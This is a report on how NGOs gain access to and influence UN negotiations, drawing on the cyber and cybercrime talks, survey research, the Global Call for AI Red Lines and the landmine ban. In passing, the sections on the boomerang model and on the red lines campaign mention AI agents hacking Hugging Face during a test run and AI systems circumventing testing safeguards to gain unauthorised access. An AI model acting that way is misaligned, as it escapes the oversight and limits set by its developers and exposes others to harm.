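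The book attributes NGOs' access more to what governments and international organisations want than to pressure from campaigners. Michael Zürn, a political scientist who reviewed it, summarises its argument as saying that organisations admit outsiders because they need help with increasingly demanding tasks. Another reviewer, Duncan Snidal, thought its biggest surprise was that states were more central to the process than civil society. On this account, an NGO gets access mainly when it has something governments lack, such as technical knowledge or people on the ground.

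Security bodies have opened to outsiders less than most other bodies. One likely reason is that governments get much of their information on security from their own armed forces and intelligence services, so they need outsiders less. Another is that they have more to lose if an outsider learns their position or publicises their conduct. Cyber security doesn't fit the first reason well, because private companies run much of the infrastructure and many governments openly say they need the companies' expertise. Russia still blocked them, because a no-objection rule lets one government exclude participants even when most others need them.

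Access also depends on the stage of the negotiation. *Explaining cooperation between IGOs and NGOs* (2012) sets out the incentives for admitting NGOs at each stage of policymaking. States as a group are unlikely to want NGOs present while they are making a decision, though individual delegations may still share information with a friendly NGO.

### Attending, speaking, submitting text and seeing drafts

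Even an accredited organisation may have little chance to be heard. In the Global Mechanism, it can attend plenary sessions and review conferences, and speak in sessions set aside for stakeholders. Elsewhere it can speak only after the states have finished, if there is time and the chair allows it. By then, few delegates may still be in the room. In the earlier working group, organisations without accreditation could speak only after the formal meeting had ended, when many delegates had usually left, according to SC Media's *Major tech groups, nonprofits iced out of UN working group*.

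The right to submit text is limited. The Mechanism's secretariat posts an organisation's paper on a web page, but only states negotiate, so the proposal goes no further unless a government takes it up. Under ECOSOC's similar rules for conferences, an NGO's participation is welcome but "does not entail a negotiating role", and its papers do not normally become official documents.

Neither set of rules gives NGOs a right to see drafts. ECOSOC's rules let the Secretary-General distribute whatever documents he judges appropriate, and the Mechanism's rules on stakeholders do not mention drafts. An organisation without the current draft may spend its three minutes objecting to a sentence that delegates deleted the night before. In practice, it often has to get the text from a sympathetic delegation.

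The right to attend loses most of its value when states bargain behind closed doors, as they did over the weapons expert group's mandate in 2023. Observers in the plenary then hear little more than governments reading out positions they have usually already published.

Calling a meeting "informal" can open it to civil society organisations or shut them out. In the cyber talks it let excluded organisations back in. In the autonomous weapons talks in 2022, Reaching Critical Will reports, Russia tried to declare meetings informal to keep civil society out, and it disputed the place of observers again in 2026. An organisation deciding where to spend its time should therefore ask whether it will be in the room when states change the text, whatever the meeting is called.

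Some contact with governments needs no accreditation. ELAC (2022), an institute at the University of Oxford, told the cyber group that it had worked mainly through its own expert meetings, where government representatives and lawyers discussed how international law applies in cyberspace. But an institute needs money and a reputation to attract diplomats to its meetings.

### Travel, visas and language

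Organisations also need money to use the access they have. According to UNODA (2026), a UN sponsorship programme for the July 2026 plenary covered flights to New York, accommodation and a daily allowance for government delegates. For NGOs, the Mechanism's rules only encourage states and other stakeholders to sponsor participants from developing countries. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher whose think tank Russia had blocked in 2022, told SC Media that the vetoes might leave more room for organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America. She added that some of them could not afford to attend regularly and that the meetings were usually not streamed.

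Accreditation does not guarantee a visa either. An organisation that learned on 30 June 2022 that it could attend had less than four weeks to get its representative to New York, which may be impossible for someone who lives elsewhere and needs a visa appointment.

Language is another barrier. Written statements to ECOSOC must be in one of the UN's six official languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish), so a group that works in Portuguese or Swahili has to translate its statement before the UN will circulate it. Online access can lower some of the barriers to taking part. According to the United Nations, López announced that the thematic groups would be hybrid and broadcast on UN Web TV, although she strongly encouraged people to attend in person. Someone watching from Nairobi can hear what delegates say in the meeting but can't talk to them in person afterwards.

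## Does being in the room produce influence?

Access probably helps NGOs influence UN decisions, but the number of meetings they attend is an unreliable measure of that influence. In a survey of more than 400 NGOs, those with more access to an international organisation rated their own influence on it higher. But rights groups had unusually wide access to the negotiations on the UN Cybercrime Convention and failed to remove the surveillance powers they objected to. They did better on points where a large bloc of governments already agreed with them.

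### Trading information for access

Political scientists who study lobbying in the United States and the European Union often describe it as an exchange. Tallberg and colleagues apply the same idea to international organisations and call it information-access exchange.

The theory starts from officials' uncertainty. Suppose a delegate has to decide whether her country should support mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents. She needs to know what such incidents look like, whether developers could comply, and how the people affected would react. Her ministry may have nobody who can tell her, but an NGO that has collected incident reports and talked to those affected can. In return, the NGO usually wants access instead of money, such as a meeting or an invitation to comment on a draft.

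Both sides know that the NGO will present its information in a way that favours its cause. Officials try to screen out unreliable groups, for example through accreditation, but checking everything would be too much work. They accept some bias in exchange for research they did not have to do themselves. Their decisions are therefore somewhat closer to what the NGO wanted than they would have been without its information.

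Besides expertise and stakeholders' views, NGOs can trade information about whether governments are keeping their promises, because they often work closer to the people who suffer when a government breaks them. Under the exchange theory, officials expect NGOs to be partial and deal with them anyway, whereas some earlier scholars thought that NGOs quickly lose influence if they seem partial.

The theory predicts that NGOs have more influence if they supply more information and if they have more access, and that supplying information increases their influence partly by helping them get access. Tallberg and colleagues tested these predictions against three other explanations of influence: money and staff, alliances with other organisations, and the ability to mobilise public opinion.

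### What the survey found

Between December 2011 and July 2012, the researchers approached a random sample of 900 NGOs active in five international organisations, and 423 completed the questionnaire. They telephoned 303 NGOs active in the UN's central bodies, such as the General Assembly and ECOSOC, and 223 took part. They sent a web survey to 597 NGOs active in the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the African Union, the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States, and only 200 completed it. The sample included business associations.

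Respondents rated their organisation's impact on policy in the body they were most involved in, from 1 (none) to 10 (extremely high). They also reported how often they provided expertise and stakeholders' views (combined into a scale from 0 to 6) and how many formal or informal opportunities for involvement they had (from 0 to 3).

The table gives the basic statistical model's results for each group of NGOs. Each number is the change in self-rated influence, in points, associated with a one-step increase in that factor when the other factors stay the same. An asterisk marks results that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if there were no relationship.

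| Factor and scale | UN | UNEP | Three regional organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providing information (0–6) | 0.38* | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Access (0–3) | 0.52* | 1.09* | 1.28* |
| Resources, by number of staff (1–7) | −0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Ties with non-profit bodies (0–3) | 0.22 | −0.56 | 1.41* |
| Ties with for-profit bodies (0–3) | 0.38* | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Mobilising public opinion (0–9) | 0.03 | 0.07 | −0.27* |
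| NGOs in the model | 173 | 55 | 57 |

At the UN, an NGO that very commonly provided both kinds of information would rate its influence about 2.3 points higher than one that provided none (6 × 0.38 = 2.28). Going from no opportunities for access to many adds about 1.6 points (3 × 0.52 = 1.56). Access has a smaller total effect despite its larger coefficient because its scale has fewer steps. Both differences are substantial on a ten-point scale, although the whole model explains only about a quarter of the variation between NGOs.

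Neither staff numbers nor public mobilisation had a detectable effect at the UN. Even going from the bottom to the top of the mobilisation scale would add less than a third of a point. The result for ties with for-profit bodies is less stable than it looks in the table. It weakened when the researchers controlled for the stage of policymaking at which an NGO was active, and lost statistical significance when they instead controlled for the NGO's subject area. The coefficient shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34, so such ties may well help, but the survey is weak evidence that they do.

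The results for the other organisations only partly match those for the UN. At UNEP, providing information had no clear direct effect on influence in the basic model, but NGOs that provided more of it had more access, and those with more access reported more influence. In the regional organisations, access mattered, but providing information had no direct or indirect effect. Ties with other non-profits also helped, while NGOs that did more to mobilise public opinion rated their own influence lower. The researchers suspect that these NGOs campaigned publicly because they could not get a hearing inside the organisations.

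Subject matter may explain the difference. Of the NGOs at the regional organisations, 93% worked on human rights and 36% on security, compared with 79% and 29% at the UN. States guard their control closely in both fields and may be less willing to let outsiders' information affect their decisions. But the samples for UNEP and the regional organisations are small, so the difference could also be partly due to chance.

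Timing also seems to matter. NGOs at the UN that worked on formulating policy or on decisions reported more influence than others, while those that worked on implementation or monitoring did not. The Stockholm Resilience Centre, where one of the study's authors worked, adds in its summary, *How to be heard as a small fish in a big pond* (2016), that organisations typically bring NGOs in at the implementation phase, when there is less left to change.

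### Can the survey show that access causes influence?

The NGOs rated themselves, so their answers may be biased. Tallberg and colleagues checked the groups with the clearest motives to distort their answers. On average, ratings did not differ significantly between NGOs that receive membership fees and those that don't (p = 0.29), and businesses' ratings were almost the same as those of non-profits (p = 0.99). The 19 UN and government officials they interviewed did not see systematic differences between these kinds of NGO either. They also cite a study of the US Congress that, like the one of the Danish parliament, found close agreement between self-ratings and preference attainment.

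These checks make it less likely that one type of NGO exaggerated more than another, but they do little to show whether the ratings are right on average. If every NGO had added two points to its score, the comparisons between types would have been the same.

A more serious problem is that one person at each NGO answered all the questions. An optimistic campaigner may report many opportunities for access and an influence of 8, while a discouraged campaigner at a similar organisation reports few opportunities and a 3. Answers like these would produce a link between access and influence even if access had no effect, and none of the checks rules this out.

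Causation could also run the other way, because officials may invite groups that have already proved influential. The survey took place only once, so it cannot show which came first. The researchers modelled a path from information to access to influence, but they took its direction from their theory. The interviews give that direction some support. When asked what increases NGOs' impact, 87% of the officials emphasised expertise, information on stakeholders' views, and informal contacts. Tallberg and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal and recommend that future research use objective measures of influence.

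The researchers expected information to be particularly influential when an NGO also had access, because a good briefing does little if no official reads it. They found no significant effect of this kind in any of the organisations. Information and access may both still matter, but the survey provides no evidence that each makes the other more effective.

The data also predate most AI diplomacy. Governments know little about the most advanced AI systems, so outside expertise should be more valuable to them. But much of the relevant information belongs to the companies that build them, and the UN now has its own Scientific Panel to summarise the research. A safety organisation would probably need to offer something neither the companies nor the panel provides, such as independent test results or evidence of how a rule works in practice.

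### The UN Cybercrime Convention

The negotiations on the UN Cybercrime Convention gave civil society much better access than the cyber security talks held at the same time. Russia proposed the treaty, and the General Assembly voted in December 2019 to begin work on it, despite opposition from the European Union, the United States and many rights groups. According to CIVICUS Lens' *UN Cybercrime Convention*, the groups feared that governments would use it to suppress dissent. Once they could no longer stop the treaty, they tried to limit the harm it could do.

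The committee of states that drafted the treaty approved a list of organisations that could attend meetings, speak and make written submissions. From 2022 the committee also consulted them between sessions. About 130 organisations and experts signed a letter before the first negotiating session asking for human rights protections. The groups coordinated closely with one another and issued joint statements with technology companies. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024), by two analysts at a research organisation that studies organised crime, says the process was widely recognised as inclusive.

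In July 2024, shortly before the last session, 36 organisations wrote to the EU's negotiators with the changes they still wanted, in a letter titled *Urgent Appeal to Address Critical Flaws in the Latest Draft*. The table compares their main demands with the adopted text, as published in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025). "Cyber-dependent" crimes, such as hacking, are those that someone can commit only with computer systems.

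| Demand | Adopted text | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only clearly defined cyber-dependent crimes | Also covers online fraud, child sexual abuse material and sharing intimate images without consent | No |
| Protect security researchers by making criminal intent and harm part of the offences | States "may" require dishonest intent for hacking and serious harm for damaging data; authorised testing is exempt from the offence on hacking tools | Mostly not |
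| Make platforms liable only for intentional participation in a crime | The article on companies' liability does not mention intent | No |
| Add privacy, legality, necessity and proportionality to Article 6, on human rights | Article 6 lists several freedoms but none of these; the preamble mentions privacy | No |
| Require independent approval before surveillance, and tell the people affected afterwards | Article 24 requires proportionality, but independent review only "as appropriate" under domestic law, and no notification | Partly |
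| Delete the powers to compel technical help and to collect data in real time | All remain | No |
| Limit investigative powers and cooperation to the treaty's own crimes | Powers cover electronic evidence of any crime; states can share evidence on any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years | No |

The table understates what the groups gained, because a letter written at the end lists only the problems that earlier rounds had not solved. CIVICUS Lens, which belongs to an alliance of civil society organisations, credits advocacy with narrowing the list of crimes, expanding the article on human rights and adding a right to an effective remedy. It also reports that the most blatant attempts to criminalise online expression failed.

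The human rights article did change during drafting. Under an early United Nations draft, states were to apply the treaty in accordance with human rights law and consider vulnerable groups. The adopted Article 6 has a second paragraph, under which nothing in the treaty permits the "suppression of human rights or fundamental freedoms", including freedom of expression and peaceful assembly. Walker and Oliveira consider this the treaty's strongest protection against abuse.

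It is harder to say who caused the change. Walker and Oliveira trace the paragraph to a proposal that Canada made on behalf of 66 states and the European Union, and credit the states that pushed for limits. The British government supported their brief. CIVICUS Lens has an interest in crediting civil society groups instead, but an interviewee in its *The global reach of the UN Convention against Cybercrime makes strong oversight* describes the safeguards as the bare minimum that members of the Budapest Convention, an older cybercrime treaty, needed to join the new one. If so, some version of them would probably have been in the text without any campaign. The groups may have helped Canada write its proposal or persuaded other states to support it, but showing that would take evidence of who sent what to whom, and when.

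On the last day, Iran asked for votes on removing the new paragraph, the safeguards in Article 24, and a clause that lets a state refuse to help prosecute someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. Dozens of states supported removal, according to the digital rights group EFF, but this was far short of the required two-thirds majority. The safeguards survived because enough governments voted for them, and the voting rule helped. In 2021 the committee had adopted Brazil's proposal to require two thirds when consensus failed, instead of the simple majority that Russia preferred. Under a strict consensus rule, Iran could have held up the whole treaty until others dropped the safeguards.

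The groups had the same access when they argued for a narrower scope, but they lost. Many governments wanted the treaty mainly so they could collect and share electronic evidence, and they broadly agreed on a wide scope from early on. Canada and New Zealand led the opposition but could not find enough support. Technology companies sided with the rights groups, but this made little difference. Nick Ashton-Hart, who represented more than 100 of them, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UN Adopts Controversial Cybercrime Treaty* that the last session had even weakened the text in key areas. Access was much the same on both issues, so it cannot explain why the groups did better on one than the other. A more likely explanation is the number of governments that already agreed with them.

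Being part of the UN did not guarantee success either. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) supported the new paragraph in Article 6 and asked states to name specific human rights treaties in the article, but the adopted text names none.

Governments and civil society groups disagree about the value of the safeguards included in the treaty. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes rights online, calls them "robust" in its *FOC Joint Statement on the Adoption of the UN Convention Against Cybercrime* (2025). Russia complained before the adoption that the treaty was "oversaturated" with them, according to Gulf News' *UN approves its first treaty targeting cybercrime*. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a freedom of expression group that signed the July letter, says Article 6 is important in theory but that the treaty lacks specific safeguards for the powers it creates. EFF points out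 that most of the investigative powers are mandatory, while each state decides how to apply the safeguards. Russia's complaint suggests that the protections were a real concession, but their effect will depend heavily on national law.

The groups' access did not carry over into implementation. The treaty does not require a review mechanism or input from NGOs. At the signing ceremony in Hanoi, civil society faced "significant barriers to participation", according to the Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention*.

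### NGO members of government delegations

Some NGOs get closer still by joining a government's delegation. At the 2011 climate conference in Durban, more than 70% of the 193 countries had at least one civil society representative in their delegation, and these representatives made up about 18% of all delegates. *Civil society participation in global governance* (Böhmelt, Koubi and Bernauer, 2013), which reports these figures, counts businesses as civil society. Unlike observers, members of a delegation can attend unofficial sessions between governments, receive official documents and present proposals.

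*A closer look at the information provision rationale* (Böhmelt, 2012) studied climate delegations from 1995 to 2004 and concluded that governments' need for information was unlikely to explain who was included. If governments gave NGOs this access in exchange for information, those with the weakest civil services should do it most. Vanuatu fits that pattern, having tended to appoint NGO representatives skilled in environmental law. Across the delegations studied, however, countries with better bureaucracies were more likely to include civil society.

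Böhmelt and colleagues suggest that governments include NGOs to gain legitimacy and because other governments do. The researchers found that this copying was more likely among governments with many ties to others through international organisations. China's delegation to the 1992 Rio conference was reportedly embarrassed to have less civil society representation than other countries. A survey of 50 delegates in Durban also pointed to legitimacy as a motive, though some governments worried about losing control.

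This does not refute the survey by Tallberg and colleagues, which dealt with access to international organisations. A national government has ministries to do its research, while an international secretariat often has few experts of its own. But it means NGOs can get very close to a negotiation for reasons unrelated to what they know. A government that wants an NGO in its delegation for appearances has little reason to follow its advice.

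Neither study of delegations measured whether the NGO members changed their government's position or the final agreement. Some indirect evidence suggests that they can. Böhmelt and colleagues warn that NGO members may push a government's position in a direction it dislikes, disagree with it openly or leak confidential information. Governments would have less reason to worry about sovereignty if NGO members had no effect. A government can reduce the risk by choosing organisations that already agree with it, but then it gains little legitimacy and the NGO has less to change.

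Even in climate talks, where NGOs have these opportunities, advising a delegation may not be their most effective approach. Rietig (2015), in *Public pressure versus lobbying*, concludes that NGOs influence the outcome most when they work with the media to mobilise public pressure. Tallberg and colleagues, however, found no detectable effect from this strategy at the UN.

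## Is it better to persuade delegates or to press governments from outside?

Persuading delegates tends to work better on technical questions and early in a negotiation. Public pressure is more useful once a government has decided to say no, if it cares what the public thinks. Many organisations do both. For example, AI safety groups launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025, combining an open letter with workshops for diplomats. A year later, many governments were asking for similar things, but they will almost certainly not reach an international agreement by the campaign's deadline, the end of 2026.

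### What the two strategies involve

An inside strategy means dealing directly with negotiators. For example, an organisation briefs a delegation, drafts wording for a friendly state to propose as its own, comments on the chair's draft, or invites officials to a private workshop. An outside strategy means mobilising public opinion through open letters, press conferences, petitions or marches, so that a government worries about how its position looks.

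Some groups campaign publicly because they cannot get a meeting, but groups with good access do it too. When the European Commission was preparing a directive on radioactive waste, Greenpeace protested publicly and met EU officials privately, while FORATOM, the nuclear industry's association, relied almost entirely on private contact. In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an AI think tank, and six governments co-sponsored a forum on autonomous weapons in New York. That same month, FLI's president, Aguirre, demanded criminal liability for executives whose AI systems cause significant harm (*Statement*, 2026).

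The two strategies can support each other. If a minister has just faced questions about an open letter, their delegate has a reason to read the briefing that comes with it. Campaigners who talk to delegates also learn which sentence in the draft text is worth campaigning on. But Tallberg and colleagues point out that both strategies take extensive resources, so richer organisations are more able to combine them.

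### Who chooses which

In a 2017 article, Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg, two of the researchers behind the survey of NGOs at the UN and other organisations, used survey data to examine why NGOs rely on inside or outside lobbying. An NGO wants to influence policy, but it also has to keep its members and donors to survive. Political scientists call this second aim organisational maintenance. It favours outside lobbying because supporters can see a march but not a briefing. *Going Public*, a book chapter on human rights groups, places the article among those that treat organisational maintenance as the main reason for campaigning publicly. Other scholars put more weight on how much attention an issue already gets, or on the type of group.

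Organisations may campaign publicly partly to keep their supporters, and a campaign can do that without changing any delegate's mind. This may help explain why the survey found no detectable effect of public mobilisation on influence at the UN.

Hanegraaff, Beyers and De Bruycker (2016), in *Balancing Inside and Outside Lobbying*, drew on 232 interviews at world trade and climate conferences. They wanted to explain why groups appeal to voters at home, which should not achieve much because most of what diplomats negotiate is remote from those voters. Part of their explanation is that groups compete for the resources they need to survive, and this competition affects how they mix inside and outside lobbying.

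Among NGOs that lobby the EU, the choice between persuasion and outside pressure seems to depend more on features of the issue, such as its complexity, than on features of the organisation. In *Lobbying global venues*, a study of lobbying over internet privacy rules, Antoine (2025) argues that groups invest in both strategies when a policy is complex and they have more resources. AI safety is complex, so well-funded groups will probably do both, while smaller ones have to choose.

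All of this concerns what groups choose, which may differ from what works. Rietig looked at results and concluded that public pressure combined with media work had the most influence on climate talks. She found that lobbyists at the conference centre usually had little influence, though they did better if they were active early in the negotiations and a government delegation came to treat them as insiders. Demonstrators needed a clear message and favourable media coverage. Unlike this report, she counts lobbying in the corridors as an outsider strategy and reserves "insider" for NGO members of government delegations. Her finding is therefore stronger evidence against casual lobbying at a conference than against working closely with a government.

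### The boomerang

Some groups cannot press their own government, because it ignores them or punishes them for trying. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described a way around this, the "boomerang", in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). A group that gets nowhere at home sends information to allies abroad. Those allies press their own governments or an international organisation, which then press the group's government.

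One of their cases is Argentina under the military government that took power in 1976. Human rights groups and exiles passed evidence of disappearances to organisations abroad, and the United States cut military aid. In 1979 the generals let the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights visit the country.

Tallberg and colleagues quote Keck and Sikkink, who held that a campaign succeeds if its network is strong, closely connected and able to gain leverage over its target. Leverage can be material, such as aid or trade, or moral, if the government minds being shamed. Keck and Sikkink also expected campaigns to work best when vulnerable people suffer bodily harm and it is easy to explain who is responsible.

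AI safety fits this model only in part. The most important target is the United States, where many leading developers are based. In September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. American groups can look for allies in Europe or Asia, but Washington depends on those governments much less than Argentina's generals depended on Washington. Access to markets is probably the best source of leverage. Aguirre wants every country to exclude AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements, which would press American developers without Washington's consent.

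Loss of control over AI is also harder to explain than a disappearance, though it became easier after AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test run in the summer of 2026. Foreign support is risky for groups in repressive countries because their governments can present it as foreign control.

### How the climate movement split at Copenhagen

Inside and outside strategies combine most easily when the people using them want the same thing. *Networks in Contention* (Hadden 2015) examines the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, where they wanted different things. The Climate Action Network, a coalition of mainstream environmental organisations, had existed since the 1980s. Its members described climate change in scientific terms as a planetary emergency, and relied on technical competence and lobbying. Climate Justice Now! began informally in 2007 and became a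 rival coalition, with more members from development and global justice campaigns.

Many new organisations joined the climate talks in the years before Copenhagen. The two coalitions moved further apart as they disagreed over tactics and how to frame the problem, even though, as Hadden notes in the chapter *The Emergence of a Divided Civil Society Network* (2015), there were many reasons to expect wider participation to make civil society more effective.

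Hadden also finds that an organisation's position in the network strongly influenced its tactics. A charity whose partners were all planning a protest might join in, while a similar charity whose partners were writing briefings might write one too. If this is right, a movement can divide even when few members deliberately choose a side.

The division was visible on the streets. Hadden recounts in the introduction that during one march a few people smashed windows and spray-painted buildings, and the police arrested more than 700 people. The remaining climate justice marchers kept their distance from the activists gathered outside the venue, chanting from about half a mile away.

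The split probably did not cause the conference's disappointing result, since even a united movement would have struggled to stop heads of state from replacing their diplomats' text. More plausibly, it left sympathetic governments without one clear demand to adopt, such as the separate article on loss and damage that many NGOs sought in Paris in 2015.

### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Sociologists call the groups with the most extreme demands or most disruptive tactics a movement's "radical flank". These groups may help moderates by making them look reasonable, so that officials agree to talk to them. They may also harm moderates if officials treat the whole movement as a nuisance and restrict everyone's access.

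The evidence that radical groups help moderate ones comes mostly from domestic politics. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that moderate civil rights organisations in the United States received more outside funding as militant groups became prominent in the 1960s. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported experiments in 2022 in which people supported a moderate group more if another group in the same movement used radical tactics. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

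These findings may not carry over to the UN, where governments and officials decide who gets in. Advocates working on alcohol and ultra-processed food said in interviews that confrontational tactics seem inappropriate for targeting the World Health Organization. At the Copenhagen climate summit, organisers barred some accredited groups, including Friends of the Earth, during protests in the second week. They also sharply cut the number of observers, but many organisations would have lost their places anyway because the venue was badly overcrowded.

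Organisations that avoid protest can still be excluded. When Russia vetoed a Polish research centre's participation in the cyber security talks, Poland argued that good behaviour does not guarantee access.

Disruption inside or around a UN meeting is a real risk for other groups, especially where a single state can block accreditation. An extreme demand in a press release probably does them little harm, though the experiments suggest it may not help them much either. A movement may also be unable to control which tactics its groups choose. *Competition and strategic differentiation among transnational advocacy groups* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2019) links the choice between radical tactics and inside lobbying to competition between groups. If moderate groups already dominate a field, a newcomer may turn radical to stand out.

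### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They define a red line as a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They launched the campaign on 22 September 2025, as world leaders met for the UN General Assembly. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, the call had more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state, and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

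By mid-2026 the list of signatories had grown to more than 300 people and 90 organisations. It included PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most powerful systems, but also the Chinese developer Z.ai and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, had signed too. On this text at least, AI safety groups avoided a split like the one at Copenhagen.

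The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that would be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign gave examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on mass surveillance, and on systems that replicate themselves without human authorisation, but it did not endorse a particular list. That probably made the call easier to sign, since PauseAI and Z.ai might not have agreed on a detailed list. It also left sympathetic delegations without a finished text to propose.

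Alongside this public appeal, the organisers say they engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries within six months. The same six areas of risk came up at every workshop, including loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and help with weapons of mass destruction. The organisers see this as a sign of potential convergence, but officials who attend a workshop on red lines are more likely than others to favour them.

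The campaign suggested several steps towards an agreement:

| Suggested step | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| States endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 | The campaign held a workshop there but reported no endorsement |
| The UN's Global Dialogue defines red lines in an outcome document in July 2026 | The co-chairs' areas of convergence left out catastrophic misuse and loss of control |
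| A group of willing countries takes up the idea | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a related call in September 2026 |
| A General Assembly resolution invites negotiations, or ministers launch them, by the end of 2026 | The September call only asked states to explore creating an institution |

Some UN officials adopted the campaign's vocabulary. In a speech on 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked governments to agree on red lines and on independent verification of AI safety (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). He also said that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

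The closest any group of governments came to backing red lines was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published on 21 September. Its 22 signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not those of the United States or China. They called for mandatory testing before companies deploy their most advanced models, independent evaluation, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross "capability thresholds". This last idea resembles a red line, but the leaders did not use that term, commit to any prohibition or set a deadline.

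Three days later, CeSIA, The Future Society and other groups welcomed the leaders' call. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they cited the end-of-2026 deadline and asked governments to immediately start negotiating international thresholds and an authority to verify them. They also wanted limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, until developers can do it safely.

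The campaign's contribution to the leaders' call is hard to judge, because governments had other reasons to act. The leaders cited AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation* (2026) had described growing pressure for rules after such incidents. Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders had warned in July that they could be close to automating AI research. Chinese and Western scientists had already used the term "red lines" in a joint statement in Beijing in 2024.

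Crediting the campaign with the leaders' wording would require a draft or dated proposal that connects the two. It is plausible that the campaign at least made the idea familiar and built contacts with diplomats before the incidents of 2026 created demand for proposals.

At a meeting in Paris on 9 November, governments and companies also promised to check the strongest models for dangerous capabilities and to alert one another to serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). But on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and on methods to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief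 calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Even if states met his one-year timetable, they would be almost a year behind the campaign's.

### Lobbying in national capitals

Delegates in Geneva and New York usually speak from instructions written by officials in their capitals. A delegate can often choose between two wordings, or report home that an argument is persuasive, but she cannot accept inspections of AI companies if her government has ruled them out. An organisation that wants to change a government's position has to reach the ministry, the leader's office or parliament.

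Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers, rather than their ambassadors to the UN, signed the leaders' call of September 2026, which shows that such decisions come from senior politicians. Similarly, briefing US diplomats cannot reverse a refusal by the president, though Congress, voters or companies might eventually change the US position.

FLI works at this level, with staff in the United States and Europe. In Aguirre's statement, it asked each country to license AI developers and make them liable for harm. A government can adopt such measures without waiting for an international agreement, but it may then want one so that its own companies do not face stricter rules than their foreign competitors. The two approaches also overlap. The signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* include Scott Wiener, who wrote AI safety legislation in California, and Brando Benifei, one of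 the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the EU AI Act.

Lobbying in capitals is expensive, and few organisations can do it in more than a handful of countries. A UN meeting brings delegates from almost every state to one place, which helps groups that want support from many smaller governments. Small states also tend to send their delegates less detailed instructions, so persuading the delegate may be enough, though it almost never will be for the United States or China.

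### When each strategy makes sense

Persuading delegates works better for technical issues. Few voters have a view on how to define a serious AI incident, but a delegate who has to negotiate the definition may welcome a draft. Moral issues are easier to campaign on, and the campaigns against landmines and autonomous weapons both relied on moral arguments. A group can sometimes choose which kind of issue to emphasise. For example, the same law might cover both the protection of children from manipulative chatbots and standards for testing models, but the first is easier to explain to the public.

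Governments become harder to persuade once they have committed to a text. Briefings on the common understandings that states are due to agree at the Global Dialogue in May 2027 will therefore probably be most useful before the consultations produce a draft. Late in a negotiation, outside pressure can still make it embarrassing for governments to delete a provision or leave without an agreement.

A government may be undecided simply because it lacks information that an NGO can supply. But transnational advocates mostly approach policymakers who already agree with them. Although this makes sense when an ally needs arguments or draft text, undecided governments then hear mainly from others.

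A government that opposes a proposal has usually heard the arguments for it, so another briefing is unlikely to change its mind. Outside pressure may change its position if it depends on voters, allies or trading partners who care about the issue. If it doesn't depend on such groups and the forum works by consensus, campaigners may achieve more by helping willing states act without that government.

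## Can campaigners and willing states go around the powers that block?

Campaigners and willing states can get around a veto by moving the negotiation to another body or a new process, which scholars call forum shifting. In 1996, campaigners and governments that could not get a landmine ban through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) started their own talks, and had a treaty within a year. The Mine Ban Treaty still has 162 members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and five European countries have recently left. For AI safety, forum shifting could produce useful rules for companies that want to sell to the countries taking part, but it could not limit what American and Chinese developers build at home.

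### How the landmine ban left the consensus forum

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on or disturbs it, and can stay dangerous for decades after a war. Six NGOs founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992. Several of them cleared mines or fitted artificial limbs, so unlike most disarmament diplomats, they knew the victims from their own fieldwork.

The CCW's members reviewed their landmine rules in 1995 and 1996. They needed consensus, and some governments wanted to keep the weapon. In May 1996 the members agreed to restrict antipersonnel mines but not ban them. The mines had to be detectable, and those outside marked and guarded areas had to destroy or deactivate themselves, but governments could put off these requirements for up to nine years.

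Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to a conference in Ottawa that October. At the end, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to come back by December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. The deadline made it harder for opponents to defeat the ban by delaying negotiations.

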